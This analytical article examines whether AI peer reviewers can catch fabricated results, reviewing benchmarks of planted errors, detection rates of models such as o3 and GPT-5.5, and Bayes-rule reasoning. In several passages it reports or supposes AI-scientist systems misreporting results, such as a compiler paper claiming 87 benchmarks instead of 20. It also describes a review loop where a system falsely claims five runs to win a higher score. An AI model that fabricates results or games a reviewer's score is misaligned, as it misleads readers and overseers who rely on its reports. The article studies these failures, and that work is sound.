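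Other developers have used similar tests. *AI-Researcher* (2025) paired accepted and rejected ICLR papers and asked six models which of each pair was better. The models chose the accepted paper in 66% to 91% of the 32 pairs. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026) matched ICLR's decisions on 76% of 650 papers when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Comparing scores gives a less favorable result. Zhang and colleagues gave 200 papers from ICLR 2025 to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the manuscript. On average, human referees had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones (6.54 against 5.02), while the tool scored them 0.25 points higher (5.59 against 5.34). The human gap is bound to be large because the conference used those scores to make its decisions. Still, 0.25 is small when scores within each group typically vary by 0.6 to 0.75 points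 around the average.

Even perfect agreement with a conference's decisions would be very weak evidence that a reviewer catches unsupported results. Suppose 2% of submissions contain fabricated results and the human referees spot and reject every one. An AI reviewer that can't detect fabrication but predicts every other decision correctly would still agree with the conference on at least 98% of papers. The margin of error on Yamada and colleagues' accuracy figures is about nine or ten percentage points, so a two-point loss would be too small to detect.

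If the referees missed the fabrications and accepted those papers, an AI reviewer that caught the fabrications and rejected the papers would get a lower mark on the test, because it would disagree with the conference.

The test papers also differ from the ones these reviewers judge inside an AI-scientist system, because people wrote them and submitted them to a selective conference. Lee and colleagues found numbers that contradicted the record in 63% of their machine-generated submissions, and a reviewer can do well on the test papers without having to deal with this problem. Claude Code's compiler paper, which claimed 87 benchmarks instead of 20, got 5.6 from the Stanford tool, almost exactly the average for accepted human papers.

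### When the score becomes the target

Another weakness of tests on old papers is that nobody wrote those papers to please the AI reviewer, while a system that revises its work in response to reviews is more or less doing that.

In one *AppliedScientist* set-up, an AI reviewer comments on a draft and the system revises it, repeating the cycle with a fresh review each time for a total of five revisions. The same reviewer also scores each version. *AppliedScientist* points out that a more capable system won't make such a loop reliable if the reviewer rewards the wrong changes. A higher final score could mean that the research has improved or that the system has learned what this reviewer scores highly.

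In case B, before the false claim about five runs is added, the draft correctly states that the 84.3% comes from a single run, and the reviewer complains that one run is not enough. The system could respond by training the classifier four more times, or by changing the sentence to "averaged over five runs", which takes seconds. A paper-only reviewer sees the same improvement either way and raises the score by the same amount. A reasonable comment could therefore prompt the false claim that a reviewer ought to catch. This mechanism is plausible but not established, since none of the studies above measures how often it happens.

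Optimizing for a score is sometimes harmless. Ding and colleagues point to mathematics, where a model's answer can be scored with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The model can then earn the reward only by producing a valid proof. Optimizing for a score becomes harmful when better wording can earn the same reward as better evidence.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how this could affect a whole research community. In the model, authors either write papers designed to win acceptance or do exploratory research that reviewers may not appreciate. Reviewers either read carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. Authors and reviewers of either kind can be people or machines.

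Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are quick. The advantage of each shortcut over the alternative is

for authors: α + βy

for reviewers: γ + κx

Here α is the advantage of writing for acceptance when every review is careful. It includes the money and effort saved, and it is negative if careful reviewers favour exploratory work strongly enough. βy is the extra advantage it gains as quick reviews become more common. γ is the advantage of quick reviewing when no author writes for acceptance, and κx is the extra advantage it gains as papers written for acceptance accumulate and add to the workload. Authors and reviewers gradually switch to whichever option has the greater advantage.

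If, for illustration, α and γ are both −1 and β and κ are both 2, each shortcut is worth taking once more than half of the other group takes theirs. If 30% of authors initially write for acceptance and 30% of reviews are quick, both shares shrink towards zero. Under the same rules and rewards, if both shares start at 70%, they grow until almost everyone takes the shortcut.

If 70% of authors write for acceptance but only 30% of reviews are quick, authors at first start to return to exploratory work, while overloaded reviewers start to review more quickly. If the reviewers adapt faster, the community ends up with quick reviews and papers written to pass them.

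AI can shift these thresholds by making it easier to write for acceptance, which raises α. If α goes from −1 to −0.4 in this example, authors benefit from the shortcut once 20% of reviews are quick, instead of 50%. If α rises above zero, they benefit even when every reviewer is careful, and the healthy state is no longer stable.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They require that quick reviews favour papers written for acceptance and that those papers add to reviewers' workload. The model also assumes that everyone has only two options, that authors meet reviewers at random and, in the basic version, that the conference has no fixed number of places. Liu and colleagues chose their numerical inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data. They present the model as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast.

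The model also leaves out fabrication. An author who writes for acceptance may report real results on a dull question, so the model can't predict how many false results would pass review. It describes a community rather than the loop inside a single AI-scientist system.

In the model, rewarding careful reviewers and auditing papers can restore the healthy state, but partial measures may fail because authors and reviewers each have little reason to change before the other group does. The designer of a single AI-scientist system controls both the AI that writes and the AI that reviews, so they can change both at once and give the reviewer the logs.

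## Can an AI reviewer recognise a fabricated paper from its text alone?

An AI reviewer that sees only the paper has to find signs of fabrication in the text, and some fabricated papers contain none. Others contain signs, but the AI reviewers tested so far have missed many of these papers or also flagged large numbers of real ones.

### Why a consistent fake gives nothing away

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, present two small tables, each showing four language models' scores on sentiment classification. They ask the reader to pick the table that came from a real training run, although neither did. They conclude that peer review judges whether results are plausible, not whether they are authentic.

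This is a trick question, not an experiment, because neither table was real. One of them isn't very convincing, since it puts RoBERTa 6.5 points below BERT, although RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT and usually scores higher on this kind of task. A specialist might have questioned that. The other table has no such oddity, and the argument behind the exercise doesn't depend on it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument precise:

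odds of fabrication after reading = odds before reading × (probability of this text if the results are invented ÷ probability of this text if they are real)

Suppose a referee believes that one paper in ten contains fabricated results, so the odds that any given paper does are 1 to 9. The referee then reads a paper reporting that a new classifier reached 84.3% accuracy, averaged over five runs. If a system that ran no experiments would be just as likely to produce this exact paper as an honest team, the text is not evidence either way, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. A more capable referee, or a panel of ten, would reach the same odds because they would be reading the same text.

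The argument therefore implies a limit on how well any reader, human or machine, can recognise fabrication in papers where the fraction is close to 1. It doesn't establish how many fabricated papers are like that. It also doesn't apply to a reviewer that reruns the experiment, because the new run provides information that isn't in the manuscript.

### Clues that a text can contain

A reviewer that reads only the paper cannot do better than guessing from the base rate unless the text contains something more common in fabricated papers than in sound ones. The main candidates are contradictions, implausible values and missing detail.

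A reviewer can find some contradictions with arithmetic alone. Suppose the paper said that the 84.3% came from a single run on 250 test images. Getting 210 images right gives 84.0% and getting 211 right gives 84.4%, so no whole number of images gives 84.3%. Psychologists use a similar check, called GRIM, on averages in published studies. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, call such tools powerful when their assumptions hold. But a fabricated figure can easily pass the check by accident. An average over five runs on the same 250 images can come to 84.3%, and on a test set of several thousand images almost any accuracy is possible.

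Implausible values are harder to judge because the reviewer has to know what is normal, and its knowledge may be out of date. Jiang and colleagues submitted their study of fabricated papers to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI authors and reviewers, where Claude Code audited the accompanying code. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) lists as a critical problem that the study relied on GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which it says do not exist. All four had been released by then. The audit cites the state of OpenAI's products in January 2025, before any of them came out, so Claude Code was probably relying on old training data. It made this mistake even with access to the code, and a reviewer that sees only the paper could make the same one about any recent model or dataset.

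Missing detail is weak evidence of fabrication because honest papers also leave out a lot. Keita and Homan cite a survey of 400 papers from two AI conferences in which a typical paper documented only 20–30% of the information needed to reproduce the work, and none documented all of it. A language model can also easily write a paragraph about hardware, batch sizes and learning rates that reads like any other, without running anything.

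Even when a paper's text contains a clue, an AI reviewer may not act on it. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested whether flaws in the logic connecting a paper's results to its claims affect automatic reviews, and found no significant effect. AI reviewers do sometimes notice such problems. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that all three reviewers of one submission pointed out that its abstract didn't match its content.

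### Invented numbers leave statistical traces

Keita and Homan's claim that nobody can distinguish real results from fabricated ones by looking at a table turned out to be too strong when Huang and colleagues tested something close to it.

They collected 1,012 recent language technology papers written by humans and had GPT-4o write 976 papers on similar topics with invented results. They then trained a conventional statistical classifier to tell the two groups apart from their tables alone.

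One of the classifier's main inputs compared the predictability of each table's headings and row labels with that of its digits, as measured by a small language model. Language models are good at imitating headings, so the headings looked ordinary in both real and invented tables. But the digits in invented tables were more often unusual for a table with such ordinary headings. The classifier also used simpler measurements, which showed that invented columns had more repeated values, smoother progressions and fewer decimal places than real ones.

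Huang and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of human papers. It caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers, but only 21.8% of a separate set of papers by GPT-5.2, a later model it was not trained on. GPT-5.2's made-up numbers may be more realistic, or the classifier may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o, in which case retraining would help. Either way, a journal using such a detector would have to keep updating it as new models appear.

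Three doctoral students in computer science also tried to sort 25 real tables from 25 invented ones. Their result is equivalent to picking the invented table from a pair containing one of each about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing. This is only a rough estimate because there were just three volunteers.

A more serious problem with applying these results to AI-scientist systems is that every fabricated paper in the study came from a machine and every real one from people, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise machine-made tables. To rule this out, the comparison would need papers that a machine wrote about experiments it really ran.

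The method would also struggle to detect misattributed numbers, because they come from a real experiment and their digits should look real. The classifier takes the median over all the tables in a paper, so one false table among several sound ones would have little effect on the result.

### Fifty invented papers among fifty real ones

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question. They gave AI reviewers 50 real ICLR submissions and 50 papers fabricated by GPT-5. The fabricated papers came from a larger set that GPT-5 wrote on 25 machine-learning topics, with instructions to make the results look convincing. The reviewers were three OpenAI models from April 2025, and they saw only the manuscripts.

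Each model did the task in two ways. In the first, it wrote a normal conference review, labelled the paper as fabricated or not, and quoted the lines that supported its label. In the second, it gave only the label and the quotations.

| Reviewer | Task | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and label | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Label only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
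| o4-mini | Review and label | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Label only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and label | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Label only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Jiang and colleagues sum this up as detection that barely exceeds chance. That is fair for five of the six rows, but a little harsh on o3 when it also wrote a review. With 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of 67% runs from about 57% to 75%, so o3 was almost certainly picking up something real. (The percentages suggest that it gave no verdict on one paper in each group, and the 67% counts those two as mistakes.)

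The other two models did much worse on the same task. GPT-4.1 labelled every paper as genuine. o4-mini flagged four papers as fabricated, all of them genuine.

Asking o3 to write a review as well as a label made it less likely to flag papers, so it flagged far fewer real ones. The same change stopped GPT-4.1 from flagging anything. A conference that tunes its instructions on one model therefore can't assume they will work on another, or on the next version of the same one.

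It is also unclear whether o3 detected fabricated results or recognised GPT-5's writing style. Jiang and colleagues describe the task as detecting AI-generated content, and the two labels were "AI-Fabricated" and "Non-Fabricated". Since GPT-5 wrote all the invented papers, the test can't separate the two explanations. If o3 relied mainly on style, it would do worse at distinguishing a machine-written paper with real results from one with fabricated results, which is what a reviewer inside an AI-scientist system has to do.

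Outsiders would have trouble investigating this from the code that Jiang and colleagues submitted to Agents4Science. According to the Agents4Science audit, the code contained neither the results, which were hosted elsewhere, nor the scripts for the detection test.

A different kind of test gave a similarly poor result. According to Liu and colleagues, Luo and colleagues found that a model checking manuscripts for hidden methodological flaws was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

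Nobody appears to have repeated Jiang and colleagues' test with reviewer models from 2026. These models are much more capable, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to how many clues a current reviewer would spot. The closest recent work, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), includes reviewers based on GPT-5.5 and Claude, but it uses real papers with planted errors. On unaltered copies of those papers, a panel judged fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms to be clearly false. This is encouraging about false alarms, but it doesn't measure the share of sound papers that a reviewer would accuse of fabrication.

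The models that write the papers have improved too, and better models leave fewer contradictions. So it's hard to predict whether repeating the test with current models as both writers and reviewers would give higher or lower detection rates. A better reviewer wouldn't help with papers whose text contains no contradictions or other traces of fabrication.

### Accepting a paper despite a warning

For the study's main result, which concerns acceptance, the three models wrote ordinary reviews with no instruction to look for fabrication. Jiang and colleagues averaged the three overall scores and used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to choose two acceptance thresholds. A threshold of 7 brought the panel's acceptance rate as close as possible to the conference's own, about 32%. At the other threshold, 6.667, a real paper had an estimated even chance of acceptance by the human referees.

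The invented papers came in six groups, each written under different instructions. In the most successful group, the panel of AI reviewers accepted 82% of papers at the more lenient threshold and 67% at the stricter one. At the stricter threshold, the panel accepts only about a third of real submissions, so it accepted these invented papers about twice as often.

Jiang and colleagues' abstract on the website of ACL, the conference that published the study in 2026, gives acceptance rates of "up to 18%" for the fabricated papers, but the preprint's abstract and the project page both give 82.0%. The higher figure fits the results, since the preprint reports acceptance rates of 52% and 69% for another group of papers, so 18% can't be the maximum. The lower figure may be a slip, because the panel rejected 18% of the papers when it accepted 82%.

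The 82% figure describes only the best of six groups under the easier threshold. In the mixed set of 100 real and invented papers, the same kind of review accepted 37% at that threshold. A panel of AI models, not a conference, made all these acceptance decisions.

In the most successful group, at least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern in its comments on 39.5% of the papers. o3 raised most of these concerns, while GPT-4.1 usually raised them about only 2–8% of papers in a group.

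The AI reviewers often scored a paper high enough for acceptance even when they raised a concern about it. This happened with between 26% and 52% of the papers o3 flagged, depending on the group, and between 50% and 100% of those o4-mini flagged. The range for GPT-4.1 was 0% to 75%, but it raised so few concerns that each percentage is based on only a few papers.

General leniency explains part of this. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, had six OpenAI models review 137 real manuscripts, of which human reviewers had accepted about 67%. o3 and GPT-5 accepted a similar share, but the other four models, including GPT-4.1, accepted more than 98%. A model that scores nearly every paper highly will do so even when its review expresses doubts. Jiang and colleagues' thresholds correct for the leniency of the panel as a whole, but not for differences between its three members, of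 which o4-mini was the most lenient.

When the reviewers were asked to check for fabrication and include a label in each review, the share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%. The acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold and from 37% to 58% at the lenient one.

This may be less of a paradox than Jiang and colleagues suggest. The figures appear to cover all 100 papers in the mixed set, because 37% of 50 isn't a whole number. If so, some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real papers, which would do no harm, but the published figures don't separate real papers from fabricated ones. They do show that warnings and scores had little to do with each other. If 86 of the 100 papers drew a warning from a panel member and the panel accepted 58, it must have accepted at least 44 papers with warnings. At least 36 of the papers with warnings must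 also have been real.

The label may have caused the rise by giving the models a separate place to record suspicions, so that the score reflected only how good the paper would be if its results were true. A human referee might also score a paper this way and expect an editor to follow up the warning. In this set-up, no editor read the warnings, and the decision depended only on the average score.

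Adding more reviewers wouldn't fix this. Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging makes a panel's scores more reliable, in the sense that they vary less from one attempt to the next. If the reviewers' random errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average of M reviewers has variance

σ² ÷ M

Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces the typical random error by about 40%, but the average still tends toward whatever score these models usually give the paper. If they tend to give a well-written fabricated paper 7.5, adding reviewers makes an average near 7.5 more likely.

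### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule also shows what an editor should conclude when o3 flags a paper. o3 flagged 81.6% of the invented papers and 44.9% of the real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by

0.816 ÷ 0.449 ≈ 1.8

A flag that carried no information would multiply the odds of fabrication by 1. The table applies o3's rates to 1,000 papers, first assuming that 10% are fabricated and then that 80% are.

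| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated papers flagged | 82 | 653 |
| Sound papers flagged | 404 | 90 |
| Share of flagged papers that are fabricated | 17% | 88% |
| Fabricated papers not flagged | 18 | 147 |
| Sound papers not flagged | 496 | 110 |
| Share of unflagged papers that are fabricated | 4% | 57% |

If 10% of papers were fabricated, five out of six flagged papers would be genuine, so no conference could reject papers because of a flag alone. A flagged paper would still be more than four times as likely to be fabricated as an unflagged one, so a flag could be a reason to look further.

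When 80% of the papers are fabricated, most flags are correct, but mainly because fabricated papers are so common. An editor who flagged all 1,000 without reading them would be right 80% of the time, and o3 improves on this by only eight points. The papers it clears are the bigger problem, since more than half of them are fabricated. An AI-scientist system that used o3 as its final check would still publish more fabricated papers than sound ones.

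A base rate of 80% is plausible for the raw output of weaker AI-scientist systems, if it includes every paper with an unsupported result. But most of those papers combine real experiments with a few false numbers, whereas Jiang and colleagues' papers were entirely invented. o3 would probably catch fewer of the mixed papers, so the 88% may well be too optimistic.

o3's false-positive rate also comes from only 49 papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 59%. If 10% of papers are fabricated, that uncertainty alone means the fabricated share of flagged papers could be anywhere from 13% to 22%.

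Nobody verified that the real submissions were sound, but this matters less than the sample size. If five of the 49 contained unsupported results and o3 correctly flagged four of those, it would have wrongly flagged 18 of the remaining 44, or 41%, and the 17% in the table would become 18%. The false-positive rate would fall substantially only if a large share of ICLR submissions were unsound.

Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a paper with an integrity flag only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would prevent the paper's average score from masking the warning. However, at o3's error rates, and if 10% of submissions were fabricated, senior reviewers would have to examine 486 of every 1,000 submissions to find 82 fabricated ones. They would also need more than the manuscript to tell which papers were fabricated.

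## How many planted errors do AI reviewers find in real papers?

In benchmarks from 2026, the best AI reviewers found between 70% and 80% of the errors that researchers had planted in real papers, while others found almost none. Researchers plant errors because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes already in a real paper, which makes it impossible to measure what share of those a reviewer missed. The detection rates are only a partial guide to how well reviewers catch fabrication, because most planted errors contradict something else in the paper and an invented result may not.

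### How the method works

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* has the most careful design. It used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. All 30 appeared after the reviewing models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the originals.

A language model then edits each paper's source file. The planted errors are misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, mathematical mistakes and "general issues", which range from typos to methods that don't match the results. Each type comes in three levels of severity. In one subtle case, the abstract gives the top of a range as 0.35 while the body gives 0.34. In a blatant one, the abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies and the paper analyses 14. A program accepts an edit only if the edit replaces a passage that occurs exactly once and the file still compiles. Each paper has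 three faulty copies with four errors each. That would make 360 errors, but one paper had too few equations to alter, so the total is 357.

The AI reviewer then reviews each copy. Three models from different companies compare the review with a record of the edits and vote on whether it identifies each error. For one paper, a researcher made 132 of these decisions without seeing the votes and agreed with the models on 127. In the other five, the models counted the error as found and the researcher did not, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

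Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, count a planted error as found only if a review comment quotes the altered passage and explains what is wrong with it. They checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, five ambiguous and two not errors, so even a perfect reviewer might not reach 100% on their benchmark.

The last step is to run the reviewer on an unaltered copy and count false alarms. Of the five benchmarks discussed here, only *Auditing AI peer reviewers* does this.

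### The same prompt, very different results

The twelve systems in the audit included three leading models from the first half of 2026, each given the same one-sentence request to write a journal referee's report. GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The gap between the best and worst was about 50 percentage points in both fields.

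The researchers also tried a prompt of nearly 6,000 words that explains how to check for each type of error. They built a reviewer, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, checks calculations by running code, and downloads cited papers to check their contents. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that seven of the systems found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

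| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
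| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

The figure for each error type is based on about 45 errors, so differences of about ten points between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

The long prompt helped the weakest model most. Much of its benefit came from naming the kinds of error to look for, because a 471-word version that contained little else raised GPT-5.5 to 69% in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning. That is about as good as Skepthical, which costs several times as much to run.

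Tools helped only when the prompt led the model to use them. Claude Code can run programs and look up papers, but with the one-sentence prompt it only read the PDF and replied. It found 29% of the astrophysics errors, fewer than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote scripts to check the arithmetic and found 61%.

Two small open models trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. One was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Both are much smaller than the leading models, which may explain most of their poor results, but a model can evidently learn to write like a referee and still be bad at finding mistakes.

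Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Beyond Imitation*, a study from Sakana AI. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers. To rank the errors by importance, they had a model map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods support one another, then counted the steps from each altered passage to a main claim. A contradiction zero steps away denies a main claim outright. For example, in one paper about defending an image model against attacks, the altered text says that the defence doesn't work.

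Their own reviewer, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and reads the paper three times before commenting, found more than 70% of the contradictions at distance zero in at least one of four attempts. The next best system found about a quarter as many. The weaker systems included The AI Scientist's reviewer, running on o4-mini, which therefore found fewer than one in five. In much the same set-up, that reviewer had agreed with conference decisions about as often as human referees agree with one another, so such agreement was evidently a poor test of whether it could notice that a paper contradicted its own main claim.

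The reviewer's design explains only part of the gap. When Teo and colleagues gave one of the older systems the same Claude model, it improved considerably but still trailed their own reviewer by a wide margin.

Alharbi (2026) also reports low detection rates in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which tested AI reviewers on 145 errors planted in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open-weight models that can read images and are much weaker than GPT-5.5. Together they found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when given one extra sentence telling them to check numbers and claims against the tables and figures.

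None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models that Lee and colleagues tested, so the best current reviewers may do better than any figure here.

### Errors that reviewers find and errors they miss

Strong models are good at finding inconsistent numbers. GPT-5.5 found 80% of them in the audit with no special instructions, and Claude Code found 91% in astrophysics with the long prompt. Weaker models rarely flag them. In Alharbi's test, Qwen2.5-VL, given only the text, found about 1% of the contradictions between numbers in the abstract or introduction and the results.

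These weaker models seem to have more trouble with errors that require comparing distant parts of a paper. They most often found invalid statistical claims, such as a method that "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". A reviewer can catch this from the sentence alone, knowing that p should conventionally be below 0.05. Pixtral-Large found 67% of these errors in the text-only version. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the tables show it rising. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare the claim with a table that may be several pages away.

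Nguyen and colleagues tested OpenAIReview, an open-source program that works through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. Using GPT-5.5, it found 83% of planted false claims and 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis. Its overall detection rate was 71.6%, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 was given the whole paper at once.

The evidence on mathematics conflicts. GPT-5.5 found at least 74% of the mathematical errors in the audit with every prompt tested. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, small changes to formulas and numbers were the hardest category, and the best system found only 47% of them. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models with extended reasoning switched off, which probably lowers detection most in mathematics. Some of the planted errors that failed the team's manual check were in this category, so the true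 rate may be a little higher.

Alharbi's reviewers found fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores when they received the figures as well as the text. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received, so a model that does this is a poor judge of whether the data in a figure is fabricated.

Citation errors were the hardest type to catch in the audit, because the evidence against them is usually in another paper. In astrophysics, the ten systems that found more than a handful of errors caught on average 9% of the subtle citation errors and 24% of the blatant ones, such as stating the opposite of what a cited paper concluded. Skepthical, which downloads the cited papers every time, found 47% of all citation errors there, and the next best system found 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded them too but, according to its records, never did.

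The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where GPT-5.5 and Claude found 58% of citation errors from memory with the long prompt alone. The models seem to know that literature better, and some of the errors were easier, such as a famous method attributed to the wrong paper. Fabricated results are more like the astrophysics citations, since no model can learn from its training what a new experiment produced.

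Omissions may be the hardest errors to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the final 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. These totals depend partly on how hard Litvak chose to make the test.

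Every system missed the same seven errors, and all seven were deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A careful referee might ask about the missing statements, but no sentence in the altered paper is wrong.

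### Pooling several reviewers

Different models find partly different errors, so combining their reviews catches more. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. Nguyen and colleagues raised the detection rate from 71.6% to 83.3% by pooling six models within OpenAIReview. In the audit, Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt were both strong at finding inconsistent numbers, but whether one found a particular error barely predicted whether the other would.

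Running the same model again was much less useful. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors.

Still, pooling leaves more errors than it would if the systems failed independently. Multiplying together the miss rates of the eleven systems that Litvak lists gives

0.29 × 0.34 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

or about one chance in 6,500 that all eleven would miss a given error. With 100 errors, the expected number missed by every system is close to zero, but the actual number was seven. Some errors are evidently hard for all of these systems.

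The pooled totals also overstate what a user would get in practice, because they count an error as found if any review mentions it. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates, and a user would have to search through them all for the 93 planted errors.

### The cost in false alarms

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and detected 71 planted errors. Nobody checked whether the other 440 or so comments were correct criticisms of the original papers, harmless quibbles or mistakes. Litvak says the benchmark doesn't measure false positives. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure them on their planted-error benchmark either, Teo and colleagues report only detections on theirs, and Alharbi used the unaltered papers to compare scores rather than to count false positives.

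If a benchmark doesn't count false alarms, a reviewer can score better by flagging more problems, and a tool that reports only its most important points will do badly. Nguyen and colleagues think this partly explains why Reviewer3 scored 26.5% on their benchmark.

Some evidence on accuracy comes from a public version of OpenAIReview running on Claude Opus 4.6. Users saw 27,587 comments but voted on only 690, liking 407 and disliking 283. A model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike and classified 109 as false positives. That is 16% of the comments that received a vote, but those are probably not a typical sample of all the comments.

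*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured the false-positive rate directly, defining it as the share of a reviewer's criticisms of the unaltered papers that the judges found clearly false. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 criticisms of the 15 machine-learning papers, and the judges found 12 of them clearly false. That is a rate of 9%, or an average of 0.8 false criticisms per paper.

The detection rate also depends on the prompt. For GPT-5.5 in astrophysics, the 471-word prompt raised detection from 60% to 69%, but it also raised the share of false criticisms from 9% to 17%. The long prompt cut that share to 3%, but detection fell back to 61%.

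Mathematical criticisms were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the checks found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. These figures are less certain than the detection rates because an unaltered paper has no list of right answers. The models that judged the general criticisms often disagreed with one another, and no human checked their verdicts.

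### Why a fabricated result is harder to find

A researcher could plant an error in the paper that reports 84.3% accuracy over five runs by changing the figure in the abstract to 83.4% and leaving the table alone. A reviewer can find this error by comparing the two. But if the system invented the 84.3%, ran the experiment only once, or took the figure from the validation set, the abstract and the table would both show 84.3%, and a reviewer comparing them would find no mismatch.

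The benchmarks deliberately leave out false numbers that fit the rest of the paper. Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in the paper so that every error was detectable. Nguyen and colleagues discarded an altered number if nothing later in the paper depended on it, because a reader couldn't tell it from a typo. These rules are sensible, since it would be unfair to mark a reviewer down for missing an error nobody could see. But because of them, a high score doesn't show whether a reviewer can catch false numbers that are consistent with everything else in the paper.

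One type of planted error in the audit, called phantom evidence, is close to fabrication. In an astrophysics paper about a radio telescope, the altered text justifies a choice by saying that shorter baselines "showed visibly degraded phase stability in our preliminary checks", but the paper contains no such checks. The audit gives no separate detection rate for phantom evidence, which it groups with broken cross-references and mismatches between methods and results. The stronger systems found on average 41% of the errors in this group in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning, compared with 54% and 71%, respectively, of typos and other cosmetic slips.

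Even phantom evidence gives a reviewer something to check, because the paper mentions a result that it never shows. Skepthical is instructed to match every mention of a figure, table or result with the corresponding item in the paper. If an AI-scientist system had also made up a table of phase stability, the mention would have a match, and this check would not catch the fabrication.

AI reviewers also detect fewer errors when the errors weren't planted. Teo and colleagues ran their reviewer on 211 papers withdrawn by their authors and compared its comments with the stated reasons for withdrawal. It raised a similar problem in 26% of the papers and exactly the same problem in 16%. For the AI Scientist's reviewer, the figures were 14% and 9%. Models had earlier scored poorly on SPOT, a 2025 benchmark that also drew on withdrawn papers, even though its prompt told them to look for errors. Most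 of the papers in Teo's test were in theoretical mathematics and physics, which these reviewers weren't built for, and flawed proofs differ from fabricated results. Even so, the drop from more than 70% on the most serious planted contradictions is large.

How much a good score on planted errors helps with fabrication depends on how often an unsupported result leaves a visible contradiction. If s is the share that do, and d is the reviewer's detection rate for contradictions, then checking the paper for consistency will find about

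s × d

of all unsupported results. With d at 70% and s at 20%, that is 14%. The 20% is invented for illustration, and none of these benchmarks estimates the real value. It is probably higher for careless systems. The false "improvement" from 0.090 to 0.093, for example, was in plain sight, and a strong reviewer from 2026 would have a fair chance of noticing it.

A paper with several visible contradictions is also easier to catch than a paper with one. In the astrophysics papers, finding one planted error said little about whether a reviewer would find another in the same paper, so the chances can be treated as roughly independent. A reviewer that finds 60% of contradictions would then notice at least one of three with probability

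1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

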